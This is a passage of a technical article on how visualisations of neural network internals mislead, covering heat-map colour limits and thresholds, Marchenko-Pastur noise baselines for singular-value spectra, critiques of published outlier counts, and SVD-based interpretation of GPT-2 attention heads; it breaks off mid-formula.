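# Visualisation methods for interpreting neural network components, and how they mislead

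## From model weights and activations to a picture

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers examine the network's weights, which are set during training, and its activations, the intermediate values it computes for each input. Even a small language model has more than a hundred million weights, too many to read one by one, so researchers summarise these numbers in bar charts, scatter plots, heat maps and diagrams. Many claims about what a network component does start with a person looking at one of these pictures.

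A chart can mislead even when every mark in it is accurate. In *Surfacing Visualization Mirages*, McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll (2020) call such a chart a mirage if a quick reading supports some message but a closer look at the data or the analysis removes that support. They were writing about ordinary statistical charts. Pictures of networks are probably more prone to this problem, because readers can check a chart of energy use against what they know about countries, but they have no independent idea of what neuron 1,702 should look like.

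### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network carries a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. *Tracr* (2023), which presents a compiler that turns small programs into transformer weights, describes it as a type of memory through which earlier layers pass information to later ones.

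Two sorts of layer alternate. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The values in the middle of that operation are the neurons. An attention layer moves information between tokens, and it consists of several attention heads working side by side. If x is the table of vectors with one row per token, a head computes

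A = softmax(x W_QK xᵀ)

output = A x W_OV

where softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The query-key matrix W_QK fixes how much each token takes from each earlier token. The output-value matrix W_OV fixes what the head copies from there. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses the same split, and adds up the outputs of all heads before they enter the stream.

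One of the two halves is much easier to plot than the other. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) points out that anyone can plot the attention pattern A and read it directly, whereas the output-value half produces a dense vector, and there is no reason its coordinates should match anything a person could name. But ease of plotting is a poor reason to rely on attention patterns. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by some thirty researchers, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) cite work suggesting that these patterns often mislead the people who study them.

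### Weights, activations and interventions

A researcher could answer different questions about the same attention head by plotting its W_OV matrix, its attention pattern on one sentence, or the drop in the model's accuracy after deleting the head.

A picture of weights needs no input text. It shows what the head would do to any vector, including vectors that never occur in practice. A picture of activations shows what happened on particular inputs, so it reflects any peculiarities in the choice of those inputs. In an intervention, the researcher replaces something inside the network and plots the effect on the output. The result depends on the replacement and on how the researcher measures the output.

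The standard intervention is activation patching. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, the researcher runs the model on "the capital of Italy is" and stores its activations, then runs it on "the capital of France is" but overwrites one component's activation with the stored Italian one. If the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", that component carries information that the difference between the answers depends on. The method does not detect information the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. In a variant called ablation, the researcher sets the activation to zero or otherwise erases it. Each patch requires another run of the model, so on large networks people often use faster estimates from gradients, which makes any plot of them approximate.

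### Singular values, principal components and features

Most of the pictures start by re-expressing a large table of numbers in terms of a few directions. Singular value decomposition does this for a matrix. For example, the matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 9) and the input (1, −1) into (3, −1). The two inputs are perpendicular, and so are the two outputs. W makes (1, 1) √45 ≈ 6.71 times as long and (1, −1) √5 ≈ 2.24 times as long. These factors are the singular values of W. Each of these input directions, together with its output direction, is a singular direction.

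Every matrix has such a set of directions. In the decomposition W = UΣVᵀ, V holds the input directions, rescaled to length one, U holds the output directions, and Σ has the singular values on its diagonal, from largest to smallest. (Papers that write activations as rows rather than columns swap the roles of U and V.) Multiplying out one direction at a time splits W into a sum of simple matrices, here one with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5) and one with rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) applies this to the matrices inside attention heads and MLP layers, on the idea that each direction can in principle support a separate function. Experiments are needed to test whether it does, because even a random matrix can be decomposed this way.

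Even this small matrix can be drawn in more than one way. The first bar is three times as tall as the second in a bar chart of the matrix's singular values, and nine times as tall in a chart of their squares, which is just as common.

Principal components come from the same calculation, applied to data. The researcher stacks activations in a table with one row per token and one column per neuron, subtracts each column's mean, and decomposes the table. The first principal component is the direction along which the rows vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all those before it. Each row has a score on each component, which gives its position in the usual scatter plot, and each neuron has a loading, which is its weight on the component. Park, Ceulemans and Van Deun (2023), in *A critical assessment of sparse PCA (research)*, distinguish the coefficients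 that build a score out of the variables, which they call weights, from those that express how strongly a variable goes with the component, which are loadings in the strict sense. The two are the same numbers in ordinary principal component analysis but differ in sparse versions, which force many coefficients to zero, so a bar chart of "loadings" from a sparse method should be labelled with which of the two it shows.

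Neither method can return more directions than the data has dimensions. This is a problem if networks store more concepts than they have neurons, as the superposition hypothesis proposes. A sparse autoencoder tries to get around the limit. This separate two-layer network learns to approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. The approximation loses a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues report a 2024 experiment that inserted an autoencoder with 16 million features into OpenAI's GPT-4. The model's prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The features also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder, so a picture of them reflects both the model and the autoencoder.

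### One tensor on its way to the page

A tensor is an array with any number of axes. Suppose a researcher is studying GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads. They patch each head at each of 15 token positions, for 100 pairs of prompts like the French and Italian ones. This produces a tensor of 216,000 measurements, but the figure in the paper will have only 144 coloured squares, one for each head.

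Because the researcher patched only attention heads, no later step can reveal that an MLP layer produced the effect. The researcher then averages the results over prompts and positions. An average effect of 10 per cent may mean 10 per cent on every pair, or a complete switch of the answer on ten pairs in a hundred and no effect on the rest. The choice between a total and a mean can even reverse a trend. McNutt and colleagues plot total world energy use by year, and it drops sharply in 2012 because many countries have no record for that year. If the analyst plots the mean instead, energy use rises sharply, because the remaining countries are members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, and use more energy than the others.

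Next the researcher normalises the numbers, dividing them by something that makes them comparable. Here a natural divisor is the full gap between the French and the Italian output, so that 0 means no change and 100 a complete switch. If there are several heat maps, the researcher also needs a rule for where each colour scale ends. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) draws the same explanation of an image classifier under four such rules. When each map is scaled to its own maximum, the peaks of all maps share a shade and seem equally important, even where their magnitudes differ drastically. *Visualization for Multivariate Gaussian Anomaly Detection in Images* (2023) uses a separate scale for each component to bring out nuances within it, and a common scale to compare components. Using both seems right, provided the caption states which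 scale is shown.

A threshold may then remove the small values, and the remaining ones need an order. Sorting gets too little scrutiny, given that it can create a pattern by itself. Any list of numbers, even random ones, forms a smooth falling curve when sorted, and singular values are sorted by definition. Similarly, rearranging a table to put similar rows together tends to produce blocks along the diagonal.

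After that, the researcher chooses the colours and finally adds the label. Writing "country head" next to a dark square makes a claim about the head's function, based on a measurement from only one family of prompts. Sharkey and colleagues say that their field has often mistaken such hypotheses for conclusions.

### The same numbers, diffuse or decisive

The table below has invented results for the six heads with the largest effects. The other 138 heads are all under 5 per cent. "Shade" is the percentage of full colour that a square receives.

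| Head | Effect (%) | Shade if full colour is at 30 | Shade if full colour is at 12 | Passes a cut-off of 15 | Passes a cut-off of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 100 | 100 | yes | yes |
| B | 12 | 40 | 100 | no | yes |
| C | 12 | 40 | 100 | no | yes |
| D | 9 | 30 | 75 | no | yes |
| E | 8 | 27 | 67 | no | yes |
| F | 6 | 20 | 50 | no | yes |

Colour limits and cut-offs chosen in good faith can still change how many heads seem to matter. Setting full colour at 30, the largest value, avoids clipping, but the reader sees one dark square on a pale background and concludes that head A does the job. Setting it at 12, the 99th percentile of the 144 heads, stops one extreme value from using up the whole colour range. *Visualization for Multivariate Gaussian Anomaly Detection in Images* gives this reason for using percentile limits. Three squares are now equally dark and three more are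 well coloured, so the job looks like the work of a group. Cut-offs have a stronger effect because they remove heads from the picture entirely. A cut-off of 15, half the largest effect, is a common sort of rule and leaves one head. A cut-off of 5, which might be the largest effect found when both prompts ask about the same country, leaves six.

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested how much such choices sway viewers in a study of 90 people. They used saliency maps, which mark the parts of a photograph that matter to an image classifier, and showed each participant either binary masks (a pixel is in or out), contour lines or heat maps. In each trial, the participant saw nine versions of one map, with different cut-offs or colour limits, and picked those that captured the object in the photograph. As the true overlap between map and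 object grew, the number of accepted versions rose nearly twice as fast for heat maps and contours as for masks. For one map of a polar bear, a participant with heat maps accepted six versions and a participant with masks accepted three. The type of display had no significant effect by itself, but it mattered more the better the map fitted the object. The study measured only whether people found a map well aligned with the object, not whether the map was right about the classifier.

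How well a colour map works depends on the data. *Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a heat map as two functions, one from place to value and then one from value to colour. By the chain rule, the contrast a viewer sees between neighbouring points is the rate at which the data change there multiplied by the rate at which the colour map changes at that value. A colour map that has most of its contrast at values that rarely occur is therefore a poor choice, even if it looks good in the legend. When the team ranked colour maps on skewed data, such as an ocean temperature field, the ranking differed substantially from one that ignores the data. The invented patching results are also skewed, with most heads near zero and a few far above.

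The best evidence on cut-offs comes from brain imaging, where researchers have long hidden everything below a statistical threshold. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) took a group analysis of 47 people and removed one person at a time. One removal cut the number of visible clusters by 25 per cent, another raised it by 18 per cent, and one cluster vanished and then came back. They also compared maps that nine teams had made from the same data. The maps seem to disagree when the cut-off is applied, but most show the same pattern at different strengths when weaker values are faded instead of hidden. The researchers recommend outlining what passes the threshold and fading the rest.

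The advice only partly applies to a grid of attention heads. Neighbouring points in a brain tend to behave alike, so faded values show what surrounds a cluster, but head 5 of a layer is no more closely related to head 6 than to head 11. A faded grid still shows the values that just miss the threshold, which are most of what matters in the table. Printing the numbers in the squares would work as well, at least for 144 of them.

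### Two questions for every picture

Better drawing makes the choices visible. It can't settle whether the pattern means anything, and for that every case needs two further questions.

Researchers can check a picture in two ways. The first is to test whether data without the apparent structure would give the same picture. A researcher builds a null model, for example by shuffling the data or randomising the network's weights, and repeats the whole analysis on it, including the sorting and colouring. For singular values, the Marchenko-Pastur law also gives the distribution expected from a large matrix of pure noise. The second is to use patching and ablation to test whether changing the displayed part of the model changes its behaviour. This check applies as much to a scatter plot as to an attribution graph, a diagram of estimated effects between features on one prompt.

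A picture can pass either test and fail the other. Removing a direction that stands far above the noise may leave the model's answers unchanged, and a head may matter to the answer even though the pattern in its plot would also appear for random data. In the invented example, the same-country prompts serve as the null model, and all six heads exceed it. To choose between the two explanations, the researcher would have to ablate head A alone, then B to F together with A intact, and see which ablation stops the model from giving its answer.

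## Singular-value charts compared with random noise

A spectrum chart plots the singular values of one matrix, which are the factors by which it stretches its inputs along particular directions. The values appear either as a curve falling from largest to smallest or as a histogram. Decomposing the matrix also gives the input and output directions, but the chart omits them, so two matrices with the same chart can stretch different inputs and send them to different places.

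The choice of axes can hide the interesting singular values. In a histogram of 4,096 singular values, one isolated large value makes a bar of height 1, which is too short to see on a linear axis when other bars reach 100 or more. A logarithmic count axis makes it visible. Some charts also average the spectra of all layers, which blurs an outlier whose position varies between layers.

A singular-value chart does not show by itself whether training gave a weight matrix any structure. The largest singular value of a square random matrix is about two and a half times the median one, so a steep start to the curve is not evidence of structure. To interpret the curve, the reader needs to see it alongside the curve for a random matrix of the same size and shape.

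### The range that noise would fill

Take a matrix whose shorter side is p and whose longer side is q, and fill it with independent random numbers that have mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the matrix is large, its singular values s fill the range

σ(√q − √p) ≤ s ≤ σ(√q + √p)

and almost none fall outside it. The Marchenko-Pastur law, which two mathematicians published in 1967, also gives the shape of the histogram inside this range. With β = p/q and x = s²/(qσ²), the density of x is

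ρ(x) = √((x₊ − x)(x − x₋)) / (2πβx), where x± = (1 ± √β)²

As *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) points out, the upper edge depends only on the noise level and the shape of the matrix. With σ = 0.02, the singular values of a 4,096 × 4,096 noise matrix range from 0 to 2.56, while those of a 1,024 × 4,096 matrix range from 0.64 to 1.92, so a value of 2.2 is unremarkable in the first but a clear outlier in the second. The second range also starts well above zero, so a singular value can be suspiciously small as well as large.

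The conference version of *Small Singular Values Matter* calls this baseline a "zero information hypothesis". A singular value outside the range is evidence against the hypothesis, but it doesn't show which part of it is wrong. Suppose every entry of the square matrix above has a mean of 0.001 instead of zero. That shift is a twentieth of the standard deviation, too small to notice in a plot of the weights, but it produces a singular value of about 4.5.

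A matrix can also contain structure that doesn't push any singular value outside the noise range. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) uses a known result that a single direction planted in noise produces an outlier only if its strength exceeds a critical level. For a square matrix, that level is half the upper edge of the noise range. In the example, a planted direction with a strength of 1.2 would leave the largest singular value at 2.56, the same as in pure noise.

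Drawing the curve for a real matrix requires an estimate of σ. The simplest estimate is the standard deviation of the entries, but large outliers inflate it, which raises the edge and can conceal moderate outliers. An alternative uses the median of the squared singular values, which a few outliers barely change. *Multidimensional Scaling of Noisy High Dimensional Data* (2018) proves that dividing this median by the median of the Marchenko-Pastur distribution for the same shape gives the right noise level in large matrices. The Marchenko-Pastur median has no simple formula, and *Beyond Explained Variance* (2026) finds it by solving an integral numerically. In the units of x, it is 0.653 for a square matrix and 0.916 for one that is four times as wide as it is high.

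Gavish and Donoho derived a separate threshold for denoising, chosen to minimise the error in reconstructing a hidden signal. For a square matrix it is about 15 per cent above the noise edge. If a line is labelled only "the random-matrix threshold", readers can't tell which of the two it is.

### Where trained models depart from noise

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, drew these charts for Google's BERT, the 410-million-parameter Pythia and Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They estimated σ from the entries of each matrix. A model stores W_QK as separate query and key matrices, and W_OV as separate value and attention-output matrices. Each of these four matrices holds all the heads of a layer side by side, so its spectrum describes those heads together, not individually.

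In all three models, the query matrices have many singular values above the noise range, while those of the attention-output matrices stay close to it. Key and value matrices also have large outliers in the layers of Pythia and Llama that the team examined. Pythia's developers released snapshots from throughout its training, so researchers can watch the outliers grow. In layer 20, the value matrix had far more outliers at the end of training than a third of the way through. Layer 2 finished with fewer and smaller outliers than layer 20.

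In Pythia's MLP layers, both the matrix that leads into the neurons and the one that leads out have singular values below the lower edge as well as above the upper one. BERT's up-projection, the matrix leading into its neurons, does too. Staats and colleagues explain this by the matrices' shape. Singular values near zero are normal in a square random matrix, so training can't make a direction stand out by weakening it. In a rectangular matrix, every direction starts with a strength well above zero, so a very low value means that training weakened that direction relative to the others.

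Staats and colleagues then checked whether the outliers were related to the data. They ran text through the models, collected the inputs to each matrix and computed the principal components of those inputs. For each singular direction, they recorded the best match among these components, measured as the dot product of unit vectors. In one BERT matrix, the best match exceeded 0.5 for outliers at both ends of the spectrum and dropped considerably in between. Random directions in BERT's 768 dimensions would give a best match of roughly 0.12. Pythia's attention-output matrix in layer 10 had no outliers and no notable matches.

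This is good evidence that training shaped the outlying directions, but weaker evidence about their function. A gradient update to a weight matrix is a sum of terms that each contain one of the layer's inputs, so we should expect some alignment with common inputs wherever training has changed a matrix a lot. In Pythia, every type of matrix already showed this alignment after 1,000 updates, though the attention-output matrix later lost it.

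### Removing small singular values

The removal experiments test function directly. Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each Pythia matrix into ten equal groups, set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Removing the largest tenth did the most harm in every case. This would be likely even if the matrices had no special structure, because the largest tenth of a square noise matrix's singular values accounts for about 31 per cent of the sum of their squares.

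In the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values hurt the model more than removing groups from the middle of the spectrum. This result is more convincing because the smallest tenth has the least stretching power of the ten groups, so removing it would be expected to do the least damage based on size alone. An analyst who kept only the large outliers, on the usual assumption that the rest is noise, would discard something the model uses.

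The team also fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and removed a tenth of the singular values either before or after fine-tuning. Removing the smallest tenth beforehand left accuracy within the error bars of five runs, but removing it afterwards made accuracy fall sharply. They conclude that small singular values become vital through fine-tuning, and they suggest this could reconcile the findings of two earlier groups, one of which found small values essential while the other got better results without them.

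The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because only the model that loses its small singular values before fine-tuning gets a chance to repair the damage. The results on Pythia also show that small values can matter in a model that nobody has fine-tuned. A fairer comparison would give both versions the same further training after the removal. The paper's warning that pruning might erase a model's alignment, the training that makes it behave as intended, is an extrapolation from BoolQ accuracy.

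In an experiment in the paper's appendix, the team trained two small image classifiers, one normally and one with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values, so that those layers remained pure noise. The team then removed 80 per cent of the summed singular values from the first two layers of each network. Accuracy fell from 53.5 to 50 per cent in the normal network, but from 46 per cent to chance in the one with frozen layers, because its later layers had learned to work with those particular random weights. A network can therefore depend on a matrix even when the matrix's singular values fit the noise curve perfectly.

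### Thousands of outliers in eleven models

*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) applies the noise range to attention matrices from eleven models, including BERT, three generations of LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen. It counts every singular value above the range as signal, and reports the number of these outliers per layer and their energy, which is their share of the sum of squared singular values.

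In LLaMA-2-7B, the query matrices average 1,519 outliers out of 4,096 singular values, and these hold 88 per cent of the energy. The value matrices average 1,392, which hold 79 per cent. Newer models often use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. Value matrices in these models have far fewer outliers: 219 in LLaMA-3-8B, 212 in Mistral-7B and 13 in the smallest Qwen. Dewage and colleagues take this to mean that sharing heads leaves the learned content of value matrices spread over many directions, without a clean split between signal and noise.

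These numbers are hard to reconcile with the charts of Staats and colleagues, who found that attention-output matrices in Llama 3.1 were close to random. For the same type of matrix in LLaMA-3-8B, a very similar model, Dewage and colleagues count 1,490 outliers, which hold 86 per cent of the energy. The two teams differ mainly in how they estimated the noise.

With γ = q/p, the ratio of the longer side to the shorter, Dewage and colleagues set

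σ̂² = median(s²) / (1 + γ)

The standard upper edge in these units is σ̂²(1 + √γ)², where σ̂² is the variance of a single entry multiplied by p. The calculations below assume that they used this edge. The squared singular values of noise lie between σ̂²(1 − √γ)² and the upper edge, and the midpoint of that range is σ̂²(1 + γ). The variance formula therefore treats the midpoint as the median, but the distribution is heavily skewed towards small values, so the median is lower. In a square matrix the midpoint is 2σ̂² and the median is only 0.653σ̂², which makes the estimated variance about a third of the true one.

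For square matrices, the rule flags any squared singular value above twice the median. In pure noise, squared singular values reach 6.1 times the median, so the rule flags some noise as well.

### The same rule applied to pure noise

The Marchenko-Pastur law gives the share of singular values that the rule would flag in pure noise. For a square noise matrix, let u be the singular value divided by the true noise level σ√q. Then u has the density √(4 − u²)/π between 0 and 2. The rule's cut-off, twice the median of u², is u² = 1.306, or u = 1.143. The singular values above the cut-off make up 31.4 per cent of all singular values and hold 71.7 per cent of the energy. The rule would therefore flag about 1,288 "outliers" in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of pure noise.

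The next table has the same arithmetic for other shapes, next to the averages that Dewage and colleagues report.

| Matrices | Shape | Outliers in pure noise | Outliers reported | Energy in pure noise (%) | Energy reported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,288 | 1,519 | 72 | 88 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, value | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,288 | 1,392 | 72 | 79 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,288 | 1,535 | 72 | 90 |
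| LLaMA-3-8B, key | 1,024 × 4,096 | 138 | 341 | 25 | 75 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 138 | 219 | 25 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, value | 256 × 1,536 | 26 | 27 | 18 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, value | 128 × 896 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 16 |

By this measure, the value matrices of the two small Qwen models are indistinguishable from noise. The close agreement also suggests that the assumption about the edge is right, since an incorrect formula would be unlikely to match both the counts and the energies of two models by chance.

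The counts for all the LLaMA matrices exceed the noise figures, so the departures from randomness are real, but the headline counts make them look much larger than they are. Averages for LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2 run from 1,391 to 1,519, which is 8 to 18 per cent more than the 1,288 that noise would give. A count of this size is therefore poor evidence of structure, although it doesn't follow that 1,288 of the flagged values in a real matrix are noise. Correcting the counts would require recomputing the spectra with the proper median.

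The effect of shared heads mostly disappears when the counts are compared with noise. Query matrices in LLaMA-3-8B have seven times as many outliers as value matrices, but noise alone would produce a ratio of more than nine, because the value matrices are a quarter of the height and the rule counts a smaller share of singular values as outliers in elongated matrices. The value matrices exceed their noise count by 59 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the query matrices. In the smallest Qwen, the reported ratio is 27 and the ratio for noise is about 25.

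The one comparison that holds up is between the key and value matrices in LLaMA-3-8B, which have the same shape. The key matrices have 341 outliers with 75 per cent of the energy, while the value matrices have 219 with 43 per cent, so the value matrices really do have flatter spectra.

Dewage and colleagues' formula for estimating the median is off by a factor of three for square matrices, the most ordinary shape. They list the estimate among their limitations, but write that the exact median "differs slightly" from their formula and that this could matter for unusual shapes.

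A second table in the paper is meant to count individual weights more than four standard deviations from zero, but it seems to repeat the spectral outlier counts under a different heading. It lists 48,599 extreme weights for the query matrices of LLaMA-2-7B, which is exactly the total for 32 layers with an average of 1,518.7 spectral outliers each. The other rows match in the same way. When the team later zeroed the extreme query weights of LLaMA-3-8B, there were 883,337 of them, but the table lists 49,133. The paper uses this table to claim that query and attention-output matrices hold 85 to 93 per cent of extreme weights in models with shared heads, so this claim again depends largely on the shapes of the matrices.

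### Equal numbers, unequal energy

Dewage and colleagues also set all 112,458 outliers in Mistral-7B to zero and tested the model on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy fell from 0.814 to 0.256 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, from 0.627 to 0.269 on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and from 0.823 to 0.508 on PIQA, which covers everyday physics. All three results are near chance. As a control, they zeroed randomly chosen values below the edge, equal in number to the outliers. In LLaMA-2-7B, this lowered accuracy on HellaSwag only from 0.760 to 0.710 and on MMLU from 0.458 to 0.329.

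The comparison is not decisive, because the outlier removal and the control deleted very different shares of the matrices. For an input in a random direction, the share of energy removed equals the expected share of the squared output lost. Removing the outliers took away 75 to 88 per cent of the energy of Mistral's query, key and attention-output matrices, and 44 per cent for the value matrices. Based on the reported averages, the control in LLaMA-2 removed only about 7 to 11 per cent. Deleting most of a matrix's output will usually break a model, whether or not the deleted part has any special structure. The experiments also used different models, as nobody ran the full control on Mistral or removed the outliers from LLaMA.

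Another of their results points the opposite way. They removed 7,013 singular values below the edge from only the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, or 219 per layer and about 15 per cent of the energy. MMLU accuracy fell from 0.660 to 0.254, close to the 0.250 expected from guessing. The HellaSwag score fell to 0.649, and the PIQA score barely changed. So the model needs the supposed noise in these matrices, which have the fewest outliers, to answer MMLU's exam questions. Dewage and colleagues acknowledge that the "bulk" below the edge contains learned structure, and they call the outliers a dominant part of what the model learned, but not all of it.

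The size of that collapse is somewhat uncertain because it comes from a single random selection. The team recommends repeating such removals with several selections. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) shows how much the choice of selection can matter. As a control, Xu removed randomly chosen attention heads from a Pythia model with a billion parameters. The intact model scored 4 per cent on the task. Eight random selections gave scores between 0.65 and 28 per cent, and the selection Xu had originally used gave 36 per cent.

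### Spectra without a clean edge

Even when the noise level is right, trained networks may not fit the picture of a random bulk plus some outliers. According to Dewage and colleagues, Martin and Mahoney showed in 2021 that the weights of well-trained networks often have heavy-tailed spectra. The histogram then thins out gradually, roughly as a power of the singular value, with no clear boundary between bulk and outliers. The number of outliers therefore depends strongly on where the cutoff is placed, and values just below it may be as much a product of training as values just above.

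In his slides on *WeightWatcher*, a program for inspecting such spectra, Mahoney (2022) advises researchers to test their methods on hundreds or thousands of good pre-trained models, because small toy networks can behave differently. *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations* reports heavy tails in activations too, with power-law exponents that rise gradually from layer to layer. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, which derives the spectrum exactly for one attention head and artificial data, describes the origin of outliers and deformed bulks in trained attention weights as "poorly understood".

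The singular values of some random matrices don't follow the Marchenko-Pastur law. Hayase, Collins and Karakida (2026), in *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention*, prove this for the attention pattern of a random head. The pattern depends on the product of two random matrices, query and key, and the entries of that product are not independent. In slides on the same work, Hayase and colleagues note that the product's singular values follow a different law with a wider range. For square matrices, the squared singular values of the product reach 6.75 times their mean, compared with 4 times for a single matrix. Anyone who compares the spectrum of W_QK with a Marchenko-Pastur curve will therefore see outliers even in pure noise. A suitable baseline is the spectrum of a product of two random matrices with the same shapes as the query and key matrices.

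### One number in place of a spectrum

A model with hundreds of heads has too many spectra for one page, so researchers often reduce each to a single number and rank the heads. One such number is the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions a matrix really uses. Xu defines it as

PR = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = sᵢ² / Σ sⱼ²

The ratio is 1 if a single direction holds all the energy and k if k directions share it equally. The matrix from the previous section, with squared singular values of 45 and 5, has a ratio of 1.38. The name can also refer to 1/Σ pᵢ², which gives 1.22 for this matrix.

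Very different spectra can have similar ratios. If one direction has 90 per cent of the energy and a hundred others share the rest, Xu's formula gives 2.2, close to the 2 it gives for a matrix with two equal directions. The second formula gives 1.2 for the first matrix. A spectrum chart would clearly show the difference between the two matrices.

Xu applies the ratio to activations. Each row of the matrix is a head's output on one prompt, so a ratio near 1 means the output points the same way for every prompt, and a high ratio means it varies with the content. Xu tracked the ratio for all 128 heads of a 51-million-parameter model as it learned to recall a code word from earlier in the text. For four heads, the ratio jumped from about 2 to more than 20 just as the model acquired the skill. Removing those four heads from the trained model cut its accuracy from 0.84 to 0.15, while removing four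 other heads in the same layer had no effect.

The ranking depends on how each head's history is reduced to one number. Xu compared the spread, which is the highest ratio during training minus the lowest, with a running total that is larger for heads whose ratio stays high. In a model with 124 million parameters, a head that attends almost exclusively to the previous token ranks 14th by spread and 5th by running total. The disagreement is worse in Pythia, where the ratios of first-layer heads start near 60, because untrained heads spread their attention over all positions, and then fall to between 2 and 30. Ranking by spread puts these heads at the top, so the apparent specialists are heads that have lost their initial randomness. Xu therefore prefers the running total.

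It also shows why a high ratio means little without a baseline. A randomised network would have provided one, and its heads would have scored higher than most of the trained ones.

The running total can also miss heads that a task depends on. Xu looked for the heads that let a larger Pythia model continue a repeated sequence, predicting "B" after "A B … A". Removing the six highest-ranked heads lowered accuracy from 3.7 to 2.1 per cent. A direct search through the attention patterns of all 384 heads found eleven candidates, and removing them lowered accuracy to zero. Only three of the eleven were among the thirty highest-ranked heads. Xu therefore describes the ratio as a general sign of specialisation that can't identify the heads behind a particular task.

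### Drawing the noise beside the data

A better spectrum chart would show one matrix at a time, with a logarithmic count axis and both edges of the noise range marked. The noise curve must be calculated for that matrix's shape, with the noise level estimated using the correct Marchenko-Pastur median. If a paper compares matrices of different shapes, it should plot or tabulate the excess over noise, because raw counts mostly reflect the shapes.

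The chart should show the real spectrum beside the spectrum of the same weights after shuffling. Shuffling keeps every weight but destroys the arrangement in rows and columns, so any outlier that disappears depended on that arrangement. This comparison helps when the weights include a few enormous values, which the theoretical curve handles badly. A second shuffle, within rows only, would keep the differences in size between rows and could show whether an outlier reflects only a few large rows. Dewage and colleagues recommend shuffled and untrained controls for their own maps of extreme weights. Each shuffle requires only one more decomposition per matrix, repeated perhaps ten times to show the variation.

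The ablations should then remove equal amounts of energy, which limits how much an experiment can remove. If 88 per cent of the energy lies above the edge, removing values below it cannot match removing all the outliers. The researcher therefore has to remove less from above, for instance by shrinking the largest values until 5 per cent of the total energy is gone, and then remove the same amount from the bulk in several random ways. Staats and colleagues did something close to this when they removed 80 per cent of the summed singular values from both of their image classifiers.

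Energy is still only a proxy for what the model loses. Using it assumes that inputs point equally in all directions, but the overlaps that Staats and colleagues measured show that real inputs align more with the outlying directions. Removing 5 per cent of the energy from the top of the spectrum may therefore remove much more than 5 per cent of the output on actual text. The safest way to match removals is to run text through the layer, measure how much each removal changes the output, and adjust them until the changes are equal.

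## Loadings and masks of singular directions in one attention head

A spectrum chart omits the singular directions. In GPT-2 Small, each direction is a list of 768 numbers, which a researcher has to translate into something readable to learn what an attention head does.

### Two ways to name a direction

One way to interpret a singular direction uses only the model's weights. A transformer ends with an unembedding matrix W_U, which turns the last vector in the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A head writes its output into the same stream, so a researcher can multiply one of its output directions v by W_U to get a loading for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. They then print the five or ten tokens with the largest loadings and look for a theme. Wang (2026) notes in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* that Millidge and Black read weight matrices through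 their singular directions in 2022. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) stresses that the approach has an advantage over sparse autoencoders because it needs no second network.

The other way is to run prompts through the model and record when the direction is active. The output of a head is a sum over its singular directions,

y = Σ σₖ (ν · uₖ) vₖ

where ν is the attention-weighted average of the head's inputs. The output direction vₖ never changes, while the activation ν · uₖ depends on the prompt. The query-key half of a head produces attention scores instead of a vector, so a word list suits it less well. There, each direction adds its own term to the score between two tokens, and the researcher can tabulate that term for names, verbs and so on.

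Ahmad and colleagues use both methods on GPT-2 Small, and add a third picture that shows which directions a task needs.

### A mask for every direction

Their main test is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced a circuit of about two dozen heads for this task. Name mover heads attend to a name and copy it to the output. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) reduce their attention to the repeated name, and backup name movers can do the copying when the main ones fail. Head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6, counting from zero) is a name mover.

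The weight matrices alone don't describe a head completely, because the network also adds constant vectors called biases. Ahmad and colleagues append a 1 to every input vector and place the biases in an extra row or column of the matrix. For the output-value half, with row vectors, this gives

[1, x] · [bias; W_OV] = bias + x W_OV

so a single matrix now holds everything the head does to its input. They build such augmented matrices for both halves of every head and both halves of every MLP layer, and decompose each one. A query-key matrix in GPT-2 Small has 64 directions with non-zero singular values and an output-value matrix has 65. Across the model this comes to about 37,000 directions.

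Each direction then gets a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its singular value. The team keeps the model's weights fixed and trains the masks to minimise

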